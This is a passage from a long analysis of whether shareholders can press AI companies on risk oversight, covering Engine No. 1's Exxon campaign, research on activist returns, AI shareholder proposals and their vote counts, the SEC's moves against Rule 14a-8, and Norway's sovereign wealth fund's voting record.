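Karsner beat Exxon's top losing candidate by about 73 million votes, or 1.7% of all shares. BlackRock held about 283 million shares, so he would have lost without its support. Individuals owned about 47% of Exxon, and they tend to support management when they vote at all.

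Engine No. 1 spent $12.5 million on the campaign. Its stake was so small that it would have had to add about $56 billion to Exxon's value, over a fifth of what the company was worth, for its share of the gain to cover that spending. Other shareholders would get almost all the benefit without paying for the campaign. Herbst-Bayliss reported that the fund had earned 20% on its Exxon investment by late June, after fees, but oil prices were also recovering from the pandemic. The publicity was probably valuable too, because Engine No. 1 launched an index fund that summer with the ticker symbol VOTE.

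### What changed at Exxon

In January 2022 Exxon announced a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The goal left out the emissions from customers burning its fuel, which are much larger. Engine No. 1 had complained about the same omission a year earlier.

Andrew Logan of Ceres, a network of investors concerned with sustainability, thought the new directors had made a real difference. He told Sustainable Investor that Exxon had refused for 20 years to set even a simple target for cutting emissions, and had never let investors meet the board. Others interviewed two years after the vote saw little change.

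Sceptics point to Exxon's spending since the campaign. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) reported that Exxon completed its $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources in May 2024, which more than doubled its production in the Permian Basin of Texas. In December 2025 Exxon cut its planned spending on lower-emission projects by about a third, to $20 billion. *The Illusion of Success* (Sharfman, 2022) had already argued that the campaign would do nothing to mitigate climate change.

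The sceptics are right about the climate, but the fund had not asked Exxon to stop producing oil. It had asked for projects that would make money at lower prices, and the Permian is one of the cheaper places in America to drill. It is difficult to say whether shareholders gained. Exxon made a record profit of about $56 billion in 2022, mainly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices, and it would have done so under its old board too. The campaign probably changed how Exxon dealt with investors more than how much oil it produced.

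### Exxon's lawsuit and the regulators' warning

In January 2024 Exxon sued two shareholders, the American investment firm Arjuna Capital and the Dutch group Follow This, over a proposal asking it to cut emissions faster. Companies that wanted to leave out a proposal normally asked the SEC's staff whether they would object. Exxon went to a federal court in Texas instead, and continued the case after the two investors withdrew their proposal. The judge dismissed the claims against Follow This because the group was outside his jurisdiction. He dismissed the rest of the case in June, after Arjuna promised not to submit similar proposals again.

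Other investors protested. A *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* from May 2024 warned that Exxon's suit could undermine shareholders' rights by trying to intimidate those worried about climate risk. Two faith-based investors called for votes against the chief executive, Darren Woods, and the lead director, Joseph Hooley. CalPERS voted against all twelve directors, including the three it had helped elect in 2021, who were on the board when Exxon sued. Shareholders re-elected all twelve by large margins.

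The investors who had backed Engine No. 1 later came under pressure. In October 2026 the SEC took the rare step of publishing a report on its investigation of large fund managers and state pension funds that had challenged Exxon. *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) describes the report as part of a wider effort to discourage investors from campaigning about climate risks. A fund that wants to run a similar contest over AI would need backing from the same institutions, which now have more reason to be careful about what they support.

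### Whether activist campaigns pay

*Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) covers 1,059 campaigns by 236 hedge funds at 882 American companies between 2001 and 2006. The researchers found most of the campaigns through Schedule 13D, a form that investors must file when they acquire more than 5% of a listed company and want to influence its management. They measured the "abnormal return", which is how much better or worse a share performs than expected given the wider market's performance.

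From 20 days before the filing to 20 days after it, target companies' shares earned abnormal returns of 7% to 8% on average, and these gains did not reverse over the following year. The funds achieved at least part of what they wanted in about two-thirds of cases. The gains were largest when a fund wanted the company sold. Demands about governance, such as a more independent board, produced no statistically significant gain. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a campaign for better AI risk oversight will raise a company's share price.

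Critics replied that activists raise the share price at first by cutting investment, and that the company suffers later. Martin Lipton, a lawyer who advises companies on resisting activists, challenged researchers to look beyond the first two years. Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015), in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, did so for about 2,000 campaigns from 1994 to 2007. They tracked each target's return on assets and Tobin's Q, a ratio of market value to book value, for up to five years. Compared with their industries, targets did better on both measures in each of the five years after the campaign than in the year it began. The researchers found no long-run decline even after hostile campaigns or campaigns that reduced investment.

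deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-term economic consequences of hedge fund activist interventions*, examined 1,964 campaigns from 1994 to 2011 and questioned whether the benefits were real. Earlier studies had mostly given every company equal weight. Suppose nine companies worth $20 million each gain 10%, and one worth $20 billion loses 1%. The average company has gained 8.9%, but investors as a whole have lost $182 million. In the real data, the long-run gains came mainly from the smallest fifth of targets, which were worth $22 million on average. The other targets had lost 1.6% after two years, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

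They also pointed out that activists often choose companies whose profits have been slumping, and that such companies may recover without an activist's help. When they compared targets with other companies whose profits had followed a similar trend, the improvement in profitability disappeared. Nearly all the long-run gains came from targets that were later acquired.

The two groups of researchers agree that no evidence shows long-run harm to shareholders, but disagree about whether shareholders benefit. The findings of deHaan and colleagues are more relevant to the largest technology companies, because these companies are far larger than the tiny firms that produced most of the gains and are unlikely to be acquired. Neither study measured harm to people outside the target companies, which would matter most in a campaign about AI risk.

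### Contests that involved AI

At Disney in 2024, the fund Blackwells Capital argued that the board needed more expertise in technology, including AI, mostly because Disney might miss a commercial opportunity. A larger fund, Trian, ran its own candidates at the same meeting. Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, won 94% of the votes cast and Trian's founder, Nelson Peltz, won 31%, according to preliminary results reported by TheWrap. Shareholders also rejected Blackwells' proposal to enlarge the board. The result is little evidence of how they would have voted on AI risk, since neither fund campaigned on it.

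Law360's *Activists Shift Focus To M&A, AI In Quieter Proxy Season* (2026) reported that more campaigns in the first half of 2026 were about mergers and acquisitions, and that activists increasingly used AI to find their targets. No widely reported contest has yet been mainly about the dangers of a company's AI.

### Which AI companies a challenger could beat

A challenger could win at Microsoft, Amazon, Apple or Nvidia, where each share has one vote and no single holder comes close to a majority. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' extra votes would almost certainly defeat a challenger. Anthropic's public shareholders could elect a director against the founders' wishes only if no majority of the founders agreed on how to vote. OpenAI's investors do not elect directors at all.

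Investors therefore cannot run a campaign like the one at ExxonMobil at most developers of the most advanced models, but they can at several of the companies that fund those developers and supply their computing power. A new director at Amazon could ask what tests a Claude model must pass before Amazon offers it to customers, and one at Microsoft could ask the same about OpenAI's models. Both companies also build their own models. But a director at a supplier cannot see a developer's board papers or vote on its releases.

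### What a challenger would have to show

Engine No. 1 could point to a decade of poor returns. A challenger at a technology company would need evidence that weak oversight of AI was costing shareholders money or soon would. It might show that customers had left after an AI agent leaked their data, that insurers had refused to cover the company's products, or that competitors with better controls had avoided the same losses. This case would be difficult to make at a company whose shares had recently done well. The challenger would also need candidates whom a cautious fund manager could easily defend supporting, such as someone who had run security at a large bank.

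The worst AI risks fit this argument badly. If a model helped somebody start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people who owned no shares in the company that built it. A universal owner has a financial reason to care about that harm, but a campaign based on it would look much more like the climate activism that the SEC has warned investors about. A challenger would probably have to talk about lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation instead, even if its real concern was the epidemic.

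The easiest argument to borrow from the Exxon campaign is about spending. A fund could say that a company was building data centres that would lose money unless demand for AI grew extremely fast, much as Exxon's spending depended on high oil prices. This argument might win more votes than one about safety, and could slow the company down. However, directors elected to cut costs might also cut safety testing, which brings in no revenue of its own.

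A contest is also slow. Almost six months passed between Engine No. 1's first letter and the vote, after which its candidates held only a quarter of the seats. The testers in the earlier example had two weeks before the launch, so a proxy contest could not have won them the extra six weeks. But a contest the year before might have put someone on the board who insisted on hearing from them.

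## Shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft

Since 1942 a federal regulation, now called Rule 14a-8, has required listed US companies to print qualifying shareholders' proposals in their own proxy statements and count the votes. A shareholder can therefore put a question about AI to a vote of Alphabet's owners without spending the $12.5 million that Engine No. 1 spent at ExxonMobil. Shareholders submitted about 50 proposals on AI between 2024 and 2026, and none won a majority. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8.

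### How a proposal reaches the ballot

To submit a proposal, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Each shareholder may submit one proposal per meeting, of up to 500 words, and must usually do so five or six months before the vote. The board prints its reply alongside the proposal and nearly always recommends voting against it.

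A company can refuse to print a proposal on any of 13 grounds. It might argue that it has already done most of what the filer wants, or that the proposal concerns its "ordinary business", meaning day-to-day matters that managers should decide. Apple made the second argument against an AI proposal for its 2024 meeting. The SEC's staff disagreed because the subject raised issues beyond the running of one company, and Apple had to hold the vote.

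State law leaves the running of a company to its board, so the company can usually exclude a proposal that orders the board to act. Filers therefore "request" a report or a new policy, and the board can decline even if a majority votes in favour.

Filers often withdraw a proposal before the vote because the company has agreed to part of it. The company avoids a public argument, and the filer gets something definite instead of a vote that the board may ignore. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70% of all proposals that season went to a vote, and that companies excluded or filers withdrew many of the rest. For AI proposals, the figure has averaged 90% since 2024. Companies therefore seem to make deals less often over AI than over other subjects, although they may also make less effort to exclude AI proposals.

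### Reports and committees in 2024

The proposal that Apple failed to exclude came from the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, which are linked to the main federation of American trade unions. The funds wanted a report on Apple's use of AI, the board's role in overseeing it, and any ethical guidelines the company had adopted. Apple's board opposed the proposal, but it won 37.5% of the vote. The funds made the same request at Netflix and won 43.3%, Board Agenda reported. Netflix's board had called the request "too vague" and warned that a report could reveal information useful to competitors.

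These votes are very high for proposals on a new subject. The timing probably helped, since Hollywood's writers and actors had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The request was also mild. A fund manager could vote for it without criticising anything Apple had done, because Apple had published so little on the subject.

At Amazon in the same year, only about 10% of votes supported a proposal for a new board committee to oversee the risks of AI. The committee would have involved directors in AI much more directly than a report would. Shareholders often think a board should organise its own work, and they have given later proposals of this kind similarly low support.

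### Microsoft and its military customers

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service for surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft found evidence to support the report, and in September it cut off the unit's access to some services. At Microsoft's annual meeting in December, shareholders voted on a proposal for the company to report on whether its checks on customers prevent them from using its AI and cloud products to violate human rights or the laws of war.

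GeekWire reported that the proposal had 58 co-filers and that one of the two main proxy advisers supported it, which is rare for a first attempt. An investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League campaigned against it, arguing that it was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel. The board opposed all six outside proposals that year. This proposal got 26.3% of the vote in Microsoft's final count (2025). A related proposal, about data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records, got 27.5%.

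The filers, led by a Catholic order of nuns, resubmitted the first proposal in 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports that they together hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from about $80 million a year earlier. Shareholders will vote on 8 December 2026.

### Counting the votes without the founders

Insiders hold few of Microsoft's votes, so 26% support is a fair measure of what its other shareholders think. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold most of the votes and oppose nearly all outside shareholders' proposals, so the overall result understates support among the other shareholders.

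Suppose insiders hold 51 of a company's 100 votes and cast them all against a proposal. If the proposal gets 15 votes, its headline support is 15%, but its support among independent shareholders is about 31% (15 of 49 votes). The proposal would fail even if every independent shareholder voted for it.

This calculation assumes that every shareholder votes. Insiders almost always do, but many outside shareholders do not, so insiders have a larger share of the votes cast than of all votes. Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to insiders, had 58.9% of all votes in June 2026 but about 68% of the votes cast. Multiplying the headline figure by about three therefore gives an estimate of independent support at Alphabet.

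The table shows the results for five of the proposals at that meeting. The last column comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis that treats every Class B vote as a vote against.

| Request | Filer | Board's answer | Votes for | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan and Mercy Investments | The present structure gives the company strategic flexibility | 31.1% | 95.9% |
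| Report on the data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | Existing rules on AI and data are comprehensive | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | The company's AI Principles already reduce the risk | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on gaps in control of customer and user data | Zevin Asset Management | Privacy rules and disclosures already exist | 6.0% | 18.5% |
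| Oversight of AI in the audit committee's charter | SHARE, for a Canadian church pension plan | The board has the expertise and a new risk committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |

These figures are estimates because Alphabet does not publish voting results by share class. Directors and executives own 92% of the Class B stock, and the other Class B holders may not all have voted with the board. Excluding only the votes of directors and executives lowers the estimated support for one vote per share from 96% to about 82%.

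At Meta, 26.5% of votes supported a proposal to give each share one vote. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) puts the founder's voting power at 60.8%, so independent support was at least 68% if he opposed the change. Independent shareholders at both companies have therefore voted clearly to end the founders' control, but the founders have outvoted them. The usual defence of such share structures is that these shareholders knew the terms when they bought the stock.

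Independent support also changes how companies compare. Alphabet's outside shareholders supported the proposal for a report on AI training data about as strongly as Apple's shareholders had supported the AFL-CIO's request. A proposal with the same title as Alphabet's got only 13.4% at Microsoft in December 2025. The reason for the difference isn't obvious. Alphabet's outside shareholders may trust the board less because they cannot remove it, or their proxy advisers may have given them different advice.

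The founders' votes also affect which proposals shareholders can resubmit. Under Rule 14a-8, a company can exclude a repeat proposal that got less than 5% of the vote if shareholders have voted on it once in the past five years, less than 15% if twice, and less than 25% if three or more times. At Alphabet's 2026 turnout, a proposal would have needed about 15%, 46% and 77% of independent votes to reach those thresholds. The proposal on AI training data got about 12% of the total vote in both 2025 and 2026, so Alphabet can probably exclude it next time, even though more than a third of independent votes supported it.

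### Governments' use of Google's cloud and AI

The proposal from Zevin, a Boston investment firm, was officially about "data privacy" but was much broader. It asked Alphabet's board to report on the risks from gaps in the company's control over data processed by Google's services and cloud. The report would cover how such gaps could help governments carry out surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting.

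Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026), a public letter to other shareholders, cites Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government and its work for the Pentagon. It also notes that in February 2025 Alphabet dropped a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Without that pledge, investors have to rely on the company's contracts and directors. But reporters found that Google might have little ability to see what a government does with its systems after a sale.

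Much of the letter is about the board. Alphabet told shareholders that the board and a committee oversee AI risks. Zevin replied that the company does not disclose how a high-risk contract reaches the directors, what would trigger a review, whether directors read the risk assessment for a particular deployment, or how they check that safeguards work. Someone worried about the release of a dangerous model would want the same information.

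More than 40 investors supported the campaign. Together they managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet stock, less than 0.1% of the company (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which publishes how it will vote, announced its support before the meeting on 5 June. The filers did not expect to win, but hoped that pressure would lead Alphabet to review its practices.

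The proposal received 6.0% of the vote, or about 18.5% of independent votes. This is well below the 26% that a fairly similar proposal got at Microsoft, but the gap is much smaller than the headline figures suggest. Even with a well-organised campaign and a famous supporter, about four in five independent votes were not in favour. The proposal narrowly passed the 5% mark, so Zevin can try again if the rule stays in place.

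### More proposals and less support

Zepralka and colleagues counted 12 AI proposals in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. Support in 2026 ranged from 0% to 26%, with a median of about 10%. The 26% was probably for Microsoft's human rights proposal, because the company's December 2025 meeting falls in the 2026 season.

Other counts differ because people define an AI proposal differently. FTI Consulting found 16 in 2024, up from seven in 2023, and traced the first to 2019, when Amazon's shareholders voted on a proposal about the human rights risks of its facial recognition software. Mishra and Hong, in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, also included proposals that do not mention AI if the company's business depends on AI, which can include a proposal on child safety at Meta. Some lists put Zevin's proposal under AI, and others put it under privacy.

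Support for AI proposals has fallen. Glass Lewis found that it averaged 21.4% at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. At Alphabet, a 2024 proposal to assess how AI-driven advertising affects human rights received 2.3 billion votes in favor, according to Alphabet's official count (2024). The most popular AI proposal there in 2026 received 1.5 billion.

Average support may have fallen for reasons other than investors worrying less about AI. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have reduced their support for environmental and social proposals in general, and political pressure on investors has grown. Conservative groups also now file many of the proposals, some of which get almost no votes. At Microsoft in 2025, for instance, a request for a report on censorship by generative AI got 0.7% of the vote. A few such results lower the average even if support for other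 proposals stays the same.

### What the proposals are about

Very few of these proposals concern the most severe risks from advanced AI. Mishra and Hong list the subjects raised between 2022 and mid-2025, and Zepralka and colleagues describe the 2026 proposals. Neither account mentions a proposal on testing models for dangerous abilities, AI help with biological weapons, or losing control of an AI system.

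Many filers asked about energy. In 2026, they asked Amazon, Meta and Alphabet how each company would meet its climate targets while building data centres for AI. The proposal received 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, the highest for any AI proposal at the three companies. At Alphabet, it received 7.3% of all votes and an estimated 22.6% of independent votes. All three boards said they already disclosed enough, according to *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026).

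Proposals about workers have received less support. Glass Lewis reported that a proposal for an AI advisory council at Amazon, meant to address workers' interests, got 0.001% of the vote, which suggests that hardly anyone but its filer voted for it.

Some of the newest proposals are about money. For Amazon's 2027 meeting, SOC Investment Group wants the board to report what the company earns on its AI data centres, its own models and its investments in AI developers such as Anthropic. The report would include the future revenue Amazon needs to match its past returns. Amazon expects to spend around $220 billion on long-lived assets in 2026. By SOC's figures, its investments cost $42 billion more than its operations brought in over the year to September. The proposal resembles Engine No. 1's case against Exxon's spending, but the report would not show whether the models are safe.

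The proposals on government customers come closest to addressing serious physical harm, since they deal with surveillance and the choice of military targets, but they concern what customers do with a product after a sale rather than whether the company should have released it. The audit committee proposal at Alphabet would have covered every kind of AI risk, and it got the lowest support of the five in the table. Glass Lewis thinks shareholders are reluctant to override a board unless the filer identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. Shareholders may also have worried that audit committees already have too much to do. The vote is therefore better evidence of how they viewed giving that committee the job than of how much they care about safety.

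Several factors probably explain why shareholders have filed few proposals on catastrophic risk. The regular filers are religious investors, unions, climate groups and conservative campaigners, who all had other priorities before AI became important. OpenAI has no public shareholders, and Anthropic had none until November 2026. Companies could also easily exclude a detailed request, such as one for six more weeks of testing before each launch, as an attempt to manage the company. A request for the board to explain how testers' findings reach it would be harder to exclude, and is close to what Zevin wanted to know about contracts.

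### What losing votes achieve

Most research on how boards respond to shareholder proposals covers those that win. *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* (Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, 2010) examined advisory proposals that won a majority at US companies between 1997 and 2004. Boards had often ignored these votes, but they became more willing to comply after Enron and other corporate scandals of the early 2000s. Boards were more likely to act when the vote was large or the filer was influential. Outside directors who complied were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats.

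That last finding suggests why a majority vote matters even when it isn't binding, because at the next election shareholders may vote against directors who ignored it. No AI proposal has won a majority, and directors at Alphabet and Meta would have little to fear if one did. John Hennessy, who chairs Alphabet's board, was re-elected in 2026 with 85% of the vote but only an estimated 54% of independent votes. At a company with one vote per share, 54% support would probably have alarmed the whole board.

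Proposals that are voted down might still influence boards, but more slowly. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) describes the ballot as a source of information for boards, especially on subjects such as AI where expectations are still forming. A director who sees that a quarter of shareholders want something has a reason to raise it before the figure grows. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Raimonde that a proposal can also draw other investors' attention to a risk and so might affect the share price. But a Canadian group that pressed banks and large polluters over their climate promises closed in 2026 after concluding that its approach "only works at the margins."

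The documented changes at AI companies are hard to credit to shareholder votes. For example, Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit after a newspaper investigation and protests, three months before its shareholders voted. The proposal may have added to the pressure, but there is no evidence that it was decisive.

Alphabet set up a board committee on risk and compliance in October 2025 and cited it as a reason to reject the audit committee proposal. The new committee predates the vote and probably stems from a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust, which Alphabet settled earlier in 2025 by promising a separate committee of this kind. The committee met once that year. Zevin complained that the charters written during the reorganisation no longer mentioned civil and human rights and did not mention AI.

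The strongest argument for these proposals is that they make a company defend its oversight in writing. Alphabet's shareholders now know which committee the board relies on, and can ask next year what that committee has done. This is useful, but it falls far short of AI risk oversight. The testers in the earlier example had two weeks before their company's launch, while a proposal takes about half a year to reach a vote, and that vote is on whether to request a report.

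### The SEC stops judging disputes

For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter, which said that the staff would not recommend a penalty. The staff read the arguments on both sides before deciding. Their decision did not bind a court, but companies and filers normally accepted it, and the process was far cheaper than a lawsuit.

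On 17 November 2025 the SEC staff announced that, for the 2026 season, they would stop giving their views on whether companies could exclude shareholder proposals, except when the question was whether a proposal was improper under state law. They cited limited resources after that autumn's government shutdown and said that companies already had plenty of guidance. A company that planned to exclude a proposal still had to notify the SEC and the filer. If the company stated that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, the staff would reply that they did not object, without checking that basis. Zepralka and colleagues counted 191 notices, of which 158 received such a reply.

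Companies did not exclude proposals at a much higher rate than before, partly because they feared lawsuits, and a few filers went to court. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that the disorder some people had predicted did not follow when the staff stepped back, according to ESG Dive (2026).

Amazon's experience shows that the change still mattered. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed that it could exclude five, the filers withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. Some might also have been excluded under the old system, but no neutral party examined them.

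For the 2027 season, SEC staff will not reply to exclusion notices at all. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, traces the change from no-action letters to letters of no objection and then to no reply. If a company leaves out a proposal, the filer can sue, complain in public or give up. Suing costs far more than the $2,000 of stock that the rule requires.

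### The proposal to rescind the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It argues mainly that Congress gave it power over how companies and others seek proxy votes, and it now believes this power does not include deciding which proposals a company must put before its shareholders. State law and each company's governing documents would determine that instead.

The SEC also made a policy case in its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), arguing that many of the original reasons for the rule had not proved correct or had become less convincing. It said the rule had also forced the agency to make judgments about state law and had discouraged states and companies from developing their own rules. The SEC estimated that rescinding the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. On those figures,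 someone with $2,000 of stock can impose a cost of nearly 25 times that amount on the other shareholders. One commissioner, Hester Peirce, had already suggested that filers should have a meaningful financial stake.

Opponents answer that the SEC counted the costs but put no dollar value on the benefits. In *Lobby Day*, a set of arguments for investors to take to Congress, McRitchie (2026) calls proposals a cheap early warning of risks. He cites research in which companies' shares rose by 1.3% more than expected when a governance proposal passed. He also points to "proxy access", the right of large, long-term shareholders to put their own candidates on the company's ballot. It spread from six companies to about 800, largely through shareholder proposals. This is good evidence that the rule has changed how companies are governed. It is weaker evidence for keeping AI proposals, because those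 have not passed and mostly do not concern shareholders' voting rights.

Opponents also doubt that state law would fill the gap. Boards can often change a company's bylaws without a shareholder vote, so a board could decide whether to accept proposals. Texas already lets some companies require filers to hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares. In July 2026 a group of investors proposed a compromise, asking the SEC to bring back staff review and add two weeks for the company and the filer to try to reach agreement, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*.

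Without the rule, a shareholder might still be able to raise a proposal at the meeting. But almost all shareholders vote beforehand on the company's proxy card, and the company could leave the proposal off that card. Under a second change the SEC proposed the same day, the company's managers could then vote against the proposal on behalf of any shareholder who had returned the card without ticking a box to prevent this. To collect votes themselves, filers would have to send out a separate card, as Engine No. 1 did.

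The SEC also wants to stop accepting public letters like the one in which Zevin made its case (SEC, 2026). Investors could still publish their arguments elsewhere, but other shareholders would no longer find them among the company's official filings.

The public could comment until 20 November. As of early December the SEC had not taken a final vote, and Rule 14a-8 remained in force. McRitchie warned that a decision could come before the 2027 season, and wanted any change to exempt proposals already submitted. SOC's request to Amazon might depend on such an exemption.

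Some companies may voluntarily keep letting shareholders make proposals. Microsoft agreed in September to preserve that right through 2027 (Holloway, 2026). People who bought Anthropic shares in the November offering will not have owned them for a year until late 2027, so they could first use the shareholder proposal rule, if it still exists, for the 2028 annual meeting. The founders could then vote their proposals down.

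## Norway's sovereign wealth fund: published expectations, private meetings and votes

Most large investors rarely file shareholder proposals. They publish what they expect of boards, talk to directors in private, and vote on proposals that others file. Norway's sovereign wealth fund does all three across about 7,200 companies and discloses more than most investors do. It is the largest fund of its kind and was worth about $2.2 trillion in May 2026, according to Reuters. Norges Bank Investment Management, part of Norway's central bank, runs it.

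The fund invests Norway's oil and gas wealth and owns, on average, about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. Fouche and Adomaitis reported that in mid-2025 it held 1.35% of Microsoft, a stake worth $50 billion and its second-largest after Nvidia. Holdings of this size get the fund meetings with directors, but it can't win a vote without support from many other shareholders.

### What the fund expects of boards on AI

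The fund's mandate from Norway's finance ministry is to earn the highest possible return after costs at an acceptable level of risk. It must invest responsibly within that aim, so it needs a financial reason to raise with a company the harm it does to other people. As a universal owner, the fund often has such a reason. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, its chief executive, Tangen, and its chief governance officer, Smith Ihenacho, wrote that a long-term, diversified investor would benefit from comprehensive regulation of AI. Their position is notable because the fund has so much money in companies that such rules would bind.

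In 2023 the fund published its view of how companies should handle AI. It considers the board accountable for how the company develops and uses AI, and says the board needs expertise and resources in proportion to the risk. The board should weigh competitive advantage against risks "to people and wider society". The company should also be open about AI. It should be able to explain how it designed, trained and tested its systems, and give auditors or regulators enough information to check them.

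The fund's section on risk management is the most relevant to frontier AI developers. The fund says companies should assess what their systems can't do reliably and what would happen if those systems failed. It also calls for additional controls on systems that could pose particularly severe risks, and for independent verification of both the systems and the company's risk management. However, it does not say what level of danger should stop a release, or who should decide.

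### From a policy to a meeting

In 2023 the fund sent its view on AI to the boards of 60 of its largest holdings. In an interview reported in Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024), Smith Ihenacho said she wanted directors as a group to know the company's AI policy, whether its uses of AI were high or low risk, where AI reached customers, and how open the company was about it. She did not want every board to recruit an AI expert. The fund was paying particular attention to health care.

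These are good questions for a hospital chain or an insurer. A frontier AI developer could answer all of them without revealing much, because everyone knows its work is high risk. The fund would learn more by asking how directors hear about a failed safety test and whether they have ever delayed a launch. In the earlier example, testers wanted six more weeks and the board might not have known. A director who had faced the first question a few months earlier would have had a reason to set up a reporting line from the testers.

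Outsiders cannot tell how often the fund asks companies about AI. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* reports 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies that year, including 193 meetings with board members at 165 companies. It breaks down the meetings about governance and sustainability by topic, with 863 covering how companies use their capital, 422 covering climate change and 16 covering data privacy. AI is not a separate category, though conversations about it may be included under human rights or "other governance topics". Most of what the report says about AI concerns the fund's own use of it, for example to screen new investments for signs of corruption or forced labour.

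The fund's work on market rules shows a similar gap. In 2025 it responded to 34 public consultations, on company reporting, governance, shareholder rights, and climate and nature. The report does not list AI regulation among the subjects, although the fund had said it would benefit from such regulation. The fund did help UNICEF produce guidance for companies on reporting how they affect children's rights online.

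### Votes announced in advance

Since 2021 the fund has published its votes five days before each meeting where practical, along with its reason whenever it opposes the board. In late November 2026, for example, it announced that it would vote against Elon Musk's pay at Tesla's meeting on 3 December, according to The News International (2026).

The fund announces its votes early, while other shareholders can still consider its reasoning and change their own votes, and journalists can report on them. Most investors disclose their votes only afterwards. Nolan wrote that the campaign over Google's government customers gained momentum after the fund backed it in June 2026, though the proposal got only 6% of the vote. The fund claims in its annual report that others "take notice" of its published votes. The web pages that list those votes carry a disclaimer that they are not intended to influence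 other shareholders, probably because US law regulates attempts to solicit votes. Researchers at two Swiss universities are working with the fund to measure whether its announcements change results.

The table shows how the fund voted on nine proposals about AI, or about companies that sell it to governments.

| Meeting | Request | The fund's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | For |
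| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the sources of AI training data | Against |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Outside assessment of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks | Against |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on checks against customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Against |
| Meta, May 2026 | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | For |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on risks to customer data | For |
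| Alphabet, June 2026 | Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | For |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Oversight of AI in the audit committee's charter | Against |
| Palantir, June 2026 | Assessment of the company's effects on human rights | For |

The fund tends to support requests for information about harm to people. It opposed both proposals that were directly about a board's oversight of AI, even though its own policy puts the board first. Norges Bank Investment Management explained the Amazon vote by saying that the company did not appear to have significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk. A year later, it gave the same explanation, word for word, for its vote on Alphabet's audit committee. It uses this standard text for many proposals, so a reader can't tell what satisfied the fund at either company.

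The fund's votes on proposals about companies' government customers are also hard to reconcile. Skjeseth's *Norway* (2025) noted that in December 2025 the fund sided with Microsoft's board against the proposal that followed reports of Israeli military surveillance. Six months later it supported a similar request at Alphabet and two human rights proposals at Palantir, a software company whose customers include armies and police forces. Microsoft had already investigated and cut off some services, so the fund may have thought the proposal there was less necessary. The political situation had also changed, and ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026) linked the Palantir votes to growing pressure from the Norwegian public.

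The request for a human rights impact assessment at Palantir won 56% of the votes of outside investors, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. It still failed because Palantir's founders hold most of the voting power. The fund could not have changed the result at Microsoft either, since its stake would have added only about two percentage points to the 26% the proposal there received.

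Votes on directors put more pressure on a board than votes on reports, but the fund has barely used them to influence companies on AI. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages the fund, supported every director at Alphabet in 2026. It did the same at Palantir, where it also backed all three shareholder proposals. At Meta, it supported the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and withheld its vote from only one director, John Elkann, on the ground that he had too many other commitments. It voted against Microsoft's Satya Nadella in 2024, but only because he was both chair and chief executive.

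The fund does oppose directors over other risks. In 2025 it voted against at least one director at 35 companies because of sustainability problems, which were environmental at 28 of the companies and social at seven. It could also oppose directors for poor oversight of AI without changing its policy.

### Selling the shares

If meetings and votes fail, the fund can sell. It has had two ways of doing this, one ethical and one financial.

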